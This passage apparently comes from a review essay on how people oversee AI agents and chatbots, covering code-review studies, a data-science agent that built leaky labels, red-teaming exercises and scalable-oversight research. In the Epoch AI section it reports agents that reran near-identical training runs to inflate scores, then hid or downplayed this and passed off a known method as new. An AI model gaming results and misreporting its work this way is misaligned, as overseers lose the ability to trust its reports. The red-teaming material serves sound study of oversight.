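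More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, though the association was weak (a correlation of 0.2). Jost and colleagues give two estimates of how much an increase of one standard deviation in experience raised the odds of avoiding a flaw, 23% and 43%. Several developers said they used their experience to check Gemini's code, while one admitted not knowing enough about security to tell whether the code was insecure.

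The analysis estimated a single effect of experience across all three groups, including the developers who worked without AI, so it doesn't show that experience makes people better at checking AI. Experienced programmers may simply write safer code themselves.

Self-reported security experience had no significant effect, and developers who claimed it scored slightly lower on average than those who didn't. Jost and colleagues counted anyone who had taken a security course or worked on security in their spare time as experienced, so this group probably included many people with little expertise. The finding is a reason not to choose overseers by self-reported experience, but it is only weak evidence that security knowledge is useless.

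### Faster work and better oversight

METR, a non-profit research institute that evaluates AI models, has used randomised trials to measure how AI affects programmers' speed (METR, 2026). Its first trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers knew their projects well but differed in how much they had practised with AI tools.

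Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers tended to believe that AI had saved them time, and their estimates of its effect were off by about 40 percentage points on average.

METR's trial doesn't prove that domain expertise is of little use without process skill. It randomised access to AI, not skill in using it, so it can't show how the same developers would have done with more practice. It also measured time, not how many of the AI's mistakes the developers caught. A developer who reads every line carefully will be slower than one who approves everything, and may be a much better overseer.

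The slowdown found in the first trial no longer applies to current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. The returning developers had gained practice since the first trial and the tools had improved a great deal, so the change can't be attributed to either one alone.

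The true speedup was probably larger than these estimates, because the data left out some of the people and tasks for which AI was likely to save the most time. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR now considers it likely that AI speeds developers up, but regards its data as very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, so even a precise estimate of time saved would not be based on work of equal quality.

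Surveys produce much larger figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People with more experience of AI tools reported greater gains in value. Process skill could explain this, but enthusiasts may also use AI more and rate it more generously. METR examined the public work of two people who claimed very large gains and was confident that both had overstated them.

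### How approval changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals more often but also interrupted it more (see the first section). Anthropic notes that part of the rise in automatic approval may simply reflect users changing the default setting, which requires approval for every action. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore be a reasonable response to a better agent.

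People also supervise less closely where the work is harder. On Anthropic's public interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are more of them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argued in August 2026 that automatic checks on an agent's actions are safer than constantly asking people to click "OK". He added that Claude Code's checks would still have let through 11% of the unwanted actions.

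In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that reviewers become careless. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell in the same projects during the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

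*Habituation at the Gate* interprets the fall in comments as a sign that reviewers inspected the code less. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to change, so careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less if the agents' code had improved or people had learned to give agents more suitable tasks. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not tell the two explanations apart.

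Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners. When doubts remained, 44% would withhold approval from a pull request written by AI, compared with 19% for one written by a person. They relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes, and 55% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for human-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found a similar reluctance to accept AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, and no sign that it depended on code-review experience.

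People don't always review code the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept correct and incorrect changes to code. Labelling a change as written by AI or by a person had no detectable effect on their decisions, but making the code more complex led them to accept more of the incorrect changes.

Choosing the size of an agent's task is therefore an important part of oversight. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers, too, missed more bugs in larger changes and in those that mixed several kinds of file. So the developers in the interview study who split work into small, separately testable pieces probably made errors easier to notice, both for themselves and for any second model. Splitting work well takes both process skill and domain expertise, because a person has to know how much the agent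 can handle and which parts of the program can safely be changed without changing the rest.

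## Professionals using the same data-science agent

Ma and colleagues went further than the interviews with developers by watching people supervise an agent and then grading the results. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same task and the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were data scientists, and the rest were software engineers, product managers and designers.

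The task came from a hiring test for data scientists, in which candidates had several days to work without AI. Participants had 30 minutes with the agent to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using workplace data such as hours spent in meetings and on email. Participants were told in the instructions that the data had no record of who had left.

### An accurate model that predicts nothing

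A prediction model learns from past cases with known outcomes, called labels. Here the label should have been whether each employee left, but the data didn't include it, so participants had to invent a substitute or let the agent invent one. When the researchers gave an agent the whole task in one prompt, it built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions. Data scientists call this label leakage, because the inputs already contain the answer.

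Suppose the agent labels anyone who works more than ten hours a week outside office hours as having "left", then trains a model on data that include those hours. The model learns the ten-hour rule and predicts the label correctly for 97% of employees. Testing it on employees who weren't in the training data doesn't expose the problem, because their labels come from the same rule. The model would have scored just as well if the agent had labeled the people with the least overtime as having left.

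If x is an employee's data and g(x) is the label that the agent's rule assigns, then

measured accuracy = P(prediction from x = g(x))

This formula doesn't use any data on real departures. Some agents add random noise to make the label look more realistic, but this only lowers the score. If an agent flips 5% of the labels at random, a model can expect at most 95% accuracy, and that figure still doesn't measure how well the model predicts who will leave.

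A sound notebook would include a note that the results were only a demonstration and that the company needed records of real departures. It could also use data from earlier weeks to predict a label based on a later week, so that the model would at least be forecasting something. If the agent combines several variables into a risk score and uses the score to make the label, removing only the score from the inputs doesn't fix the problem, because the model can still reconstruct it from those variables.

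### Finishing the work and understanding it

Ma and colleagues graded each notebook on completeness and validity. Completeness was whether the notebook contained the four required outputs, and validity covered the missing label, the choice of substitute, leakage and testing. They also asked participants about their own notebooks, such as what the label consisted of and which variables the model used. They used a survey to class eight participants as data science experts and 12 as novices.

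Novices' notebooks were 14.6 percentage points more complete (roughly 58% compared with 44%). Experts scored higher on validity (59% compared with 50%) and much higher on understanding (51% compared with 22%).

None of these differences is firmly established. Ma and colleagues give no significance tests for them and describe the links between expertise and the notebook scores as weak. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads gives an interval for the difference in understanding that runs from 9 points in the novices' favour to 67 in the experts' favour. The interval is wide partly because the experts' scores varied so much. Some experts had the highest scores in the study, but three of the eight scored zero. Experts with low scores had handed most of the work to the agent. One data scientist split it among three subagents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out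 of time before reviewing the result.

Seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts who trained a model had label leakage, and none of the 11 noticed. If one more expert had made the mistake, the experts' rate would have been higher than the novices'. But the only two participants who recognised or deliberately avoided the circularity were experts who worked as data scientists.

The clearest result is that the participants who understood their work best completed less of it. The notebooks of the seven with the best understanding were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whose understanding could be scored (p = 0.015). Validity was higher among the seven, at 62% compared with 51%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Two designers completed every required output but scored zero on understanding, while a data scientist with a perfect understanding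 score completed only an eighth of the task.

Part of this trade-off comes from how the researchers measured it. Participants who built less had less to explain, and questions about parts they hadn't built didn't count against them. The 30-minute limit also forced a choice that a longer deadline might not. With another day, the data scientist could probably have finished the notebook, but the designers would first have had to learn why theirs was wrong.

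### The habits behind the results

The researchers went through recordings of each session and sorted participants by how they planned and reviewed the work.

| Habit | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Planning: asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Planning: explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |
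| Reviewing: skimmed the output | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Reviewing: asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 46% | 53% |
| Reviewing: challenged the agent's method | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

Professionals who were more involved in the work tended to have better understanding (a correlation of 0.73) and less complete notebooks (−0.59). Both correlations were statistically significant, but the researchers judged involvement and, in part, understanding from the same recordings.

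This study can't separate domain expertise from dividing up a task and challenging an agent's method, two habits that look like process skill. The four people who challenged the method were all experts, and the same four had steered the agent closely while it worked. No novice worked this way from start to finish, so the study can't show how well these habits work without domain knowledge. But three other experts pasted in the instructions and skimmed the output, as many novices did.

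Several novices tried to check the work. A software engineer had agents criticise one another, and a designer asked the agent whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both ended up with complete notebooks that contained undetected leakage. The designer's question could only reveal missing parts, because the instructions didn't list leakage as something to avoid. Two other designers read the agent's work carefully, and both scored 38% on validity. One said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

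A second model doesn't reliably catch this error either. Ma and colleagues had a GPT-5.6 model propose grades using a rubric that described leakage in detail. The human graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on the leakage item, where the model sometimes missed the error. An overseer who didn't know to mention leakage would presumably get even less help from a second model.

A more pointed question might have worked without much knowledge of data science. The instructions had said the label was missing, so a novice could have asked where the agent got it and whether the model could see the same information. Nobody tested whether teaching novices to ask this would help.

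Expertise didn't guarantee careful checking. In a second half-hour, participants worked without AI, editing a plan and criticising a notebook about employees' use of Copilot. Together, these contained eight planted errors. Fourteen of the 20 participants noticed that the analysis left out people who never used Copilot, although it was meant to find out who had adopted the tool. But nobody, expert or novice, noticed that the code didn't match its description in the text, or that the write-up omitted the fact that the correlations were almost zero. Finding these errors required comparing claims with the code or the numbers, which depends on process skill as much as knowledge.

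People's confidence did not reliably indicate the quality of their work. Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with how they had used AI, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. They tended to understand their work better, perhaps because experts also tended to trust AI more. Novices also overestimated how closely they would supervise. On a five-point scale, seven of the 12 had rated themselves as more involved than they turned out to be, and none had rated themselves as less involved. But those ratings referred to their usual work, and this task was unfamiliar.

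### Who counted as an expert

The expertise score was entirely self-reported. Two product managers scored higher than four of the five data scientists. The managers may have had data-science backgrounds or just been more confident.

The score also mixes knowledge of data science with practice in using AI (see the first section), so either could explain the gap in understanding, if that gap is real. Both people who recognised the leakage were data scientists, which suggests that knowledge of data science explains it, but they are only two people. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies, which seems right for a study of 20 people from one company doing one task.

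### What teams added in a ten-day competition

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger but less controlled comparison. In October 2025, 80 people in 29 teams spent ten days on up to 17 prediction problems from six industries, such as forecasting which patients would return to hospital. They could use any AI tools. The researchers later gave the same problems to three agents working alone, all running Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the competition.

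For each problem, a team's score depended on its rank r among the n teams that submitted an answer:

score = (n + 1 − r) / n

On each problem, the best team scored 1 and any team that skipped it scored 0. The best overall score was 0.86. The three agents scored 0.51, 0.46 and 0.38, which would have placed them ninth, tenth and eleventh. Beating most of the field was less impressive than it sounds, because the median team scored 0.16, largely due to zeros for skipped problems.

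In their reports, teams credited people with the most important decisions. Some people worked out why a model was failing before telling the agent what to change. In the hospital problems, people compared patients' vital signs with normal medical ranges and gave the model the result. Others rejected complicated methods the agents proposed after finding that these lowered the score on validation data (cases held back for checking a model). Some chose a model with a slightly lower validation score because they suspected that the top-scoring one had fitted quirks of the data. Several teams began with fully autonomous agents but switched to directing an agent step by step.

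These accounts are useful descriptions of oversight, but they are weak evidence that the human decisions caused the good results. People tend to remember the ideas that worked, and nobody reran a winning entry without the human contribution. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone, but every team could use AI, so the competition had no human-only group. The agents had ten minutes per problem, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions. The researchers also designed the data so that standard methods would do badly without knowledge of the industry. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the company behind the highest-scoring agent, although that gives them no obvious reason to favour the human teams.

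It is also unclear how much of the human contribution was domain expertise. Few teams would have had specialists in all six industries, and the organisers supplied a guide to each one. Any recent model can list the normal range for blood pressure, so the people may have contributed by realising that the range was relevant and telling the agent to use it. Anyone willing to read the guide and question a standard method could have done the same.

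### When a model directs the agent

A model can now take over some of these decisions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The experts and models decided which experiment to run next and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote the code and ran the experiments for all of them. The comparison therefore separates skill at directing an agent's research from skill at programming.

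At least two experts attempted each problem, after several hours of paid reading on the subject, and the researchers kept the best attempt. They then calculated

efficiency = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

for the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of the cost per attempt. So expertise in choosing experiments is no longer a reliable advantage over AI, at least on problems like these. The experts had to choose their experiments without AI, however, so the result doesn't show that an expert would add nothing to Opus 5.5.

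TasteVal also gave everyone a trustworthy score to aim for, which Ma and colleagues' participants lacked. An agent that maximises accuracy on the employee data will keep the leakage, because leakage raises accuracy. Jaffe and Sherburn tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, on four of their problems without supplying a score. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, the drop fits the idea that human judgement matters more when someone first has to decide what to measure.

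The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, one of the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

Random variation can make a useless method look like an improvement to an overseer if the agent runs it many times and reports only the best result. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

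*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had up to 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents had rerun nearly identical training runs, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out.

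Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher, but it had partly reimplemented the human method without saying so. It had probably seen that method in training. Owen and Bye report that the researchers had to check every result themselves. This was one task with a few models, so it can't show how often agents mislead their overseers in this way.

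An overseer who read only the write-ups would have had little reason to doubt them. A non-expert with good process skill could have asked for a list of every run and noticed how many were nearly the same. But without knowing the field, they would have found it much harder to recognise that a supposedly new method was an old one.

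## Red teaming: who finds the failures of AI models

In red teaming, people test an AI system by trying to make it fail. It matters for oversight because someone has to recognise a failure before anyone can fix it. In the data-science study, nobody whose model had label leakage noticed it. Organisers have recruited many kinds of red teamers, including online crowdworkers, hackers, doctors and sociologists, so the results offer some evidence about which people notice which failures.

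### Causing a failure and recognising it

A red teamer has to write a request that leads the model to a bad answer and recognise that the answer is bad. Practice with language models should help with writing the request, and knowledge of the field with judging the answer. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, and it replies with the adult dose. A pharmacist would see the mistake, but someone who uses chatbots every day and doesn't know the right dose might decide that the model had passed.

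Let c be the chance that a request makes the model fail, and d the chance that the tester notices, as in the first section's model. Then

failures found = number of requests × c × d

Suppose a tester practised with models causes a failure with 40% of requests (c = 0.4) and recognises 30% of those failures (d = 0.3). In 100 requests, this tester finds 12 failures. A specialist with c = 0.2 and d = 0.9 finds 18. If the practised tester writes the requests and the specialist reads the answers, they find 36. This example leaves out false reports, in which testers flag answers that were fine.

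When testers judge their own results, a low success rate may mean that they caused few failures or that they overlooked many. To measure skill at causing failures separately from skill at noticing them, researchers need someone other than the tester to judge the answers.

### Differences between individual testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 US crowdworkers tried to make a chatbot say harmful things. The researchers did not define "harmful", and they collected 38,961 attempts. The crowdworkers rated their own success after each conversation and reported succeeding about 35% of the time. A model trained on crowdworkers' choices of the more harmful of two answers also scored the conversations.

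About 15% of the crowdworkers made 80% of the attempts, partly because some wanted more paid work than others. Some also reused templates to finish tasks faster. But Ganguli and colleagues used the scoring model to estimate how effective each person was, and some were much more effective than others. This fits the laboratory evidence that people differ in their skill with AI.

The researchers didn't know what expertise the crowdworkers had, so they couldn't tell whether practice, knowledge or persistence explained the differences. The measure probably also favoured failures that crowdworkers could recognise, because their judgements had trained the scoring model. A tester who drew out an insult would get more credit than one who drew out a subtle error in chemistry.

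Reviewers labelled 1,000 of the conversations by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. The researchers found no attempts to make the model write harmful code, although its training data included Python programs. They suggested that a group with more domain experts might have tried this. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found kinds of failure that the crowdworkers had missed. Their familiarity with the models may have helped, but they also worked under different conditions.

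A public exercise at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023 attracted 2,244 people, who tested eight models on 21 topics, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). They submitted 2,702 results for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for false geography, 45% for false legal information and 20% for getting a chatbot to excuse human rights violations. Because these rates are broken down by topic and not by tester, they can't show whether a lawyer would have found more legal errors than a hacker, or whether practice with chatbots helped.

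Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) chose testers for their knowledge of the subject. In November 2024 it brought together 54 specialists from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. The specialists looked for harmful stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that they produced over 1,000 successful prompts in English and regional languages.

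Campaign Asia reported that 86.1% of the bias incidents in the exercise took only one prompt, so causing them required little skill with AI. The harder part was probably knowing enough about a country and its languages to choose a revealing question and see what was wrong with the answer.

### What it takes to see that an answer is wrong

At DEF CON, the most reliable way to get a false answer was to ask a question that contained a false claim. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. The chatbot described the country's large reserves, although Qatar is not a significant producer. The contestant only needed to know that the claim was false. Someone with little domain expertise can test a model this way, but only for mistakes they think of in advance.

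Two medical exercises show what kinds of knowledge testers need to find less predictable failures. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) put 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals into mixed teams, each with at least one doctor and one person from computer science or engineering. The teams wrote 376 prompts based on realistic medical situations, and the researchers ran each one on four versions of ChatGPT.

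The teams graded the answers first. Six medical students then reviewed all 1,504, with two students per answer and a third to break ties. They found 303 answers (20.1%) inappropriate. About half of these contained inaccuracies, a third contained bias, a quarter could have harmed patients and a tenth violated privacy. Some had more than one of these problems.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-hour workshop with 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background. The participants worked in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert, and tested four models on tasks from the clinicians' own work. They reported 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. The most common problems were invented facts and misread images (six each), followed by incorrect medical knowledge and fixation on a misleading detail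 (five each).

Some failures from the two exercises were much easier to recognise than others:

| What the model did | What a person needs to recognise the failure |
|---|---|
| Gave a due date of 30 November for a patient whose last period began on 1 September | Everyday knowledge of how long pregnancy lasts |
| Described how a patient's spine had improved between two X-rays | The knowledge that both were the same image, which the testers had uploaded twice |
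| Supported advice on a patient's pain with three real but irrelevant articles | Time to look up the articles |
| Recommended a knee replacement to a patient who probably had sciatica or another condition that the operation wouldn't treat | Clinical knowledge |
| Ruled out a type of heart attack because a heart tracing lacked its typical sign | The knowledge that the sign can appear hours later |

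A careful non-expert could catch the first three failures, although checking the articles would take some reading. The last two would probably look like competent advice to someone without medical training. Chang and colleagues found that inappropriate answers tended to be subtle and took a long time to verify, so even doctors would need time to catch them.

Process skill can also reveal failures that appear only when answers are compared. Chang and colleagues describe prompts that were identical except for the patient's race, gender or name. When the patient had fallen, the model included pain treatment in the plan for White patients but left it out for Black patients. A doctor who read only the plan without pain treatment might blame an ordinary oversight, but a non-expert who compared the plans could see that they differed by race.

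Domain expertise also helps people find good questions. Chang and colleagues observed that participants with medical backgrounds contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while technical participants contributed ways of wording prompts. Knowledge of the field can therefore raise c as well as d, at least for failures that matter in practice. But the observation was the organisers' impression. The teams were mixed and the organisers didn't record who caused or noticed each failure, so we can't tell how well either group would have done alone.

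A hospital couldn't replace its testers with a list of known failures. When Balazadeh and colleagues repeated their prompts two to four months later, many of the failures had disappeared, sometimes even on the same model. In Chang and colleagues' exercise, GPT-3.5 responded appropriately to 81 prompts that a newer version responded to inappropriately. All of these models are now old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

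### When raters disagree about what failed

After the Anthropic exercise, three reviewers each rated the same 1,000 conversations for success. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement among these reviewers and the original tester with a form of kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If raters called half of the conversations successful, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

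Some of this disagreement came from differing views of what is harmful, but some may have come from raters' ignorance of the subject. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that crowdworkers could judge answers about weapons or illegal drugs. Instructions may look dangerous to someone who knows no chemistry but be useless to a chemist, so we should expect experts to sometimes report fewer failures than lay raters.

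*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) came closest to measuring the two tasks separately. In the study, 225 red teamers had 8,360 conversations with a Google model, and other participants judged whether the model had broken a given rule. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions named a demographic group to target, and members of that group made about half of the attempts. The researchers treated lived experience as a form of expertise and compared members with non-members both as red teamers and as raters.

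| | Members of the targeted group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Red teamers: attempts that made the model break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Raters: hate-speech conversations they judged to break the rule | 50% | 41% |
| Raters: stereotype conversations they judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. Belonging to the group didn't make people detectably better at causing failures, but it did change what they recognised as hate speech. Most conversations had only one kind of rater, so part of the gap could come from differences between the conversations.

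Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other raters more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, and they gave the model more credit for disclaimers. In the first section's terms, the groups seem to have differed in what they noticed, not only in how much evidence they needed before objecting.

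There was also no independent standard to show which group was right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people's judgements of offence against their own group deserve priority. That seems reasonable for hate speech, since the harm depends on how the targets experience it. The argument wouldn't apply in the same way to a drug dose, which can be wrong even if every patient finds it acceptable. The researchers also assigned medical professionals and fact-checkers to judge conversations in their fields, but didn't report how lay raters would have judged the same conversations.

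Even experts may need a procedure for settling disputes. In the medical exercise, participants from different backgrounds disagreed about what counted as an appropriate answer, and Chang and colleagues relied on the student reviewers to make the ratings consistent. Weidinger and colleagues asked raters to explain their decisions, then showed strongly conflicting explanations to a third person, who made a separate judgement. These arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side.

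Red-teaming results depend on how attack success is judged, even when the judging is automated. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers often took their criteria for a successful attack from earlier datasets or software without stating them. It also compared eight ways of judging the same outputs and found that the choice of judge and cut-off could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked safer. The study's human ratings came from one person, whose domain knowledge limited which claims could be checked.

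### What written guidance changes

Weidinger and colleagues gave red teamers detailed instructions that specified a rule to break, a situation to imitate, how hard to push the model and, where relevant, a group to target. A program varied the combinations so that the testers covered the intended areas evenly. The conversations were no more clustered by topic than those from the Anthropic and DEF CON exercises, even though those exercises gave more open instructions.

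Even with the guidance, raters didn't agree closely, with agreement of 0.50 on a scale similar to kappa. This is higher than the 0.32 in the Anthropic exercise, but the tasks, rating scales and statistics differed, so the guidance may not be the reason. Some raters also understood the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke the rule. Better definitions might settle such cases, but they wouldn't give a lay rater the knowledge to judge a diagnosis.

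A second DEF CON exercise, in 2024, used the model's documentation as the standard. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants wrote 200 reports of behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and design. Testers could support a report by comparing the model's behaviour with its documentation, without agreeing on a general definition of harm. This works well when the documentation clearly describes the expected behaviour. But if the documentation says the model gives accurate medical answers, testing that claim still requires someone who can judge whether an answer is accurate.

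IMDA had specialists help write the standard before the testing began. The red teamers took part in workshops that identified the three main bias concerns in each country, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. The summary recommends consulting locally on how harmful an answer must be to count as a failure. After the workshops, more than 300 members of the public looked for the same kinds of bias online. A few experts can guide a much larger group of testers this way, but they may also pass on their own blind spots.

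Guidance can affect how many failures testers find, as well as which types. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red teaming and ran an experiment with AI testers. They rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The AI testers made 100 attempts with each version against each of five models, 22,500 in total.

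The same AI model did all the testing, but its success rate depended on its instructions. It succeeded more often when the harm was described very generally or very specifically than when the description was in between. It also did better with instructions that included examples, and worse with those that explicitly defined harm. So guidance that helps people agree on what counts as a failure might also make them find fewer failures. However, the experiment didn't measure agreement between testers, and human testers may respond differently.

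Differences in instructions therefore make it hard to compare groups of testers across exercises. If doctors working from detailed examples find more failures than crowdworkers told to be creative, the examples may explain part of the difference. Detailed instructions could also hide the value of expertise. Weidinger and colleagues warn that strict instructions may make it harder for specialists to use what they know, and suggest offering them the instructions as starting points.

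### Testers who seldom do the same task

Few studies give the same task to people practised with AI and to people who know the field. In *STAR*, members and non-members of the targeted groups did the same tasks, but the study didn't compare people by their skill with AI. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recruited 20 people from groups that face stereotypes. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. These results show that people from such groups can find many failures, but not whether other people would have found fewer.

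In the Singapore exercise, the specialists came from nine countries and met in person, while the public came from seven and took part online over 12 days. A difference in what the two groups found could come from any of these conditions. A fairer test would randomly assign specialists and experienced AI users to the same models, instructions and time limit, then have a separate panel judge all the answers without knowing who obtained them.

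Process skill and domain expertise are also separated in professional red teaming. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who work on red teaming. Some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none reported red teaming language models with experts from outside computer science. Such teams could easily miss failures that only a specialist would recognise.

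Red teams may also spend too little time on the failures that ordinary users meet. Weidinger and colleagues sorted two sets of conversations into 20 topics: about 11,600 from three red-teaming exercises, and 3,165 in which users had flagged a bad response. Two topics (advice and recommendations; software and image analysis) together made up about 44% of the flagged conversations but less than 1% of the red-teaming ones. Limits on what testers could upload explain some of this difference, and the sorting may partly reflect differences in how the models write. Even so, testers who concentrate on offensive or dangerous answers will learn little about whether a model gives good advice.

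A red teamer expects failures and has only to look for them, while an agent's overseer is trying to finish a piece of work in which most steps may be fine. Balazadeh and colleagues' workshop came closer to oversight than most red-teaming exercises, because the organisers asked participants to use the models as well-meaning clinicians would, instead of trying to provoke a failure.

Testing has also begun to move from chatbots' answers to the applications built on them. In IMDA's next exercise, over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for leaks of private data from AI applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Recognizing a leak takes some domain expertise. Anyone can see a patient's name in a document, but the overseer also has to know who is allowed to see it. Chang and colleagues' reviewers, for example, accepted identifying details in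 a summary meant for use within a hospital but objected to them in a letter for the patient's workplace.

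## Non-experts checking answers they could not produce

Red teaming depends on someone recognising that an answer is wrong, and people who don't know the field often can't. AI safety researchers have been looking for procedures that would let non-experts recognise wrong answers. They call the problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. A procedure that worked well enough would let process skill replace domain expertise.

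### The sandwiching design

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such procedures. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The non-experts know less than the model and use the procedure to supervise it. The experts know more, stay out of the supervision, and grade the outcome. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get only sound medical advice from a language model, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. If clinicians then approve the advice, the procedure has made up for what the group didn't know. One way to score a procedure is

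share of gap closed = (non-experts with the procedure − non-experts alone) / (experts − non-experts alone)

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to a task closer to an agent's work. A person who knows little about software development directs a model as it writes the requirements for a program, and an expert judges how well the document matches what the person wanted.

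Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching test, with two simplifications. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they needed no experts to grade the results, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. With the model's help, people got 75% of the exam questions right, compared with 57% for people alone and at most 66% for the model alone. On the story questions, they got 77% right, compared with 49% for people alone and 67% for the model alone.

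The participants developed habits that look like process skill. They asked the model about each option in a separate conversation to see whether its answers were consistent. They asked for individual facts before showing it the whole question, so that a confident wrong answer wouldn't sway them. They also learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggest a simpler explanation for part of the gain. People could have done well just by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right when they sent the model more than one message. This doesn't show that questioning the model did harm, because hard questions may have caused the longer conversations.

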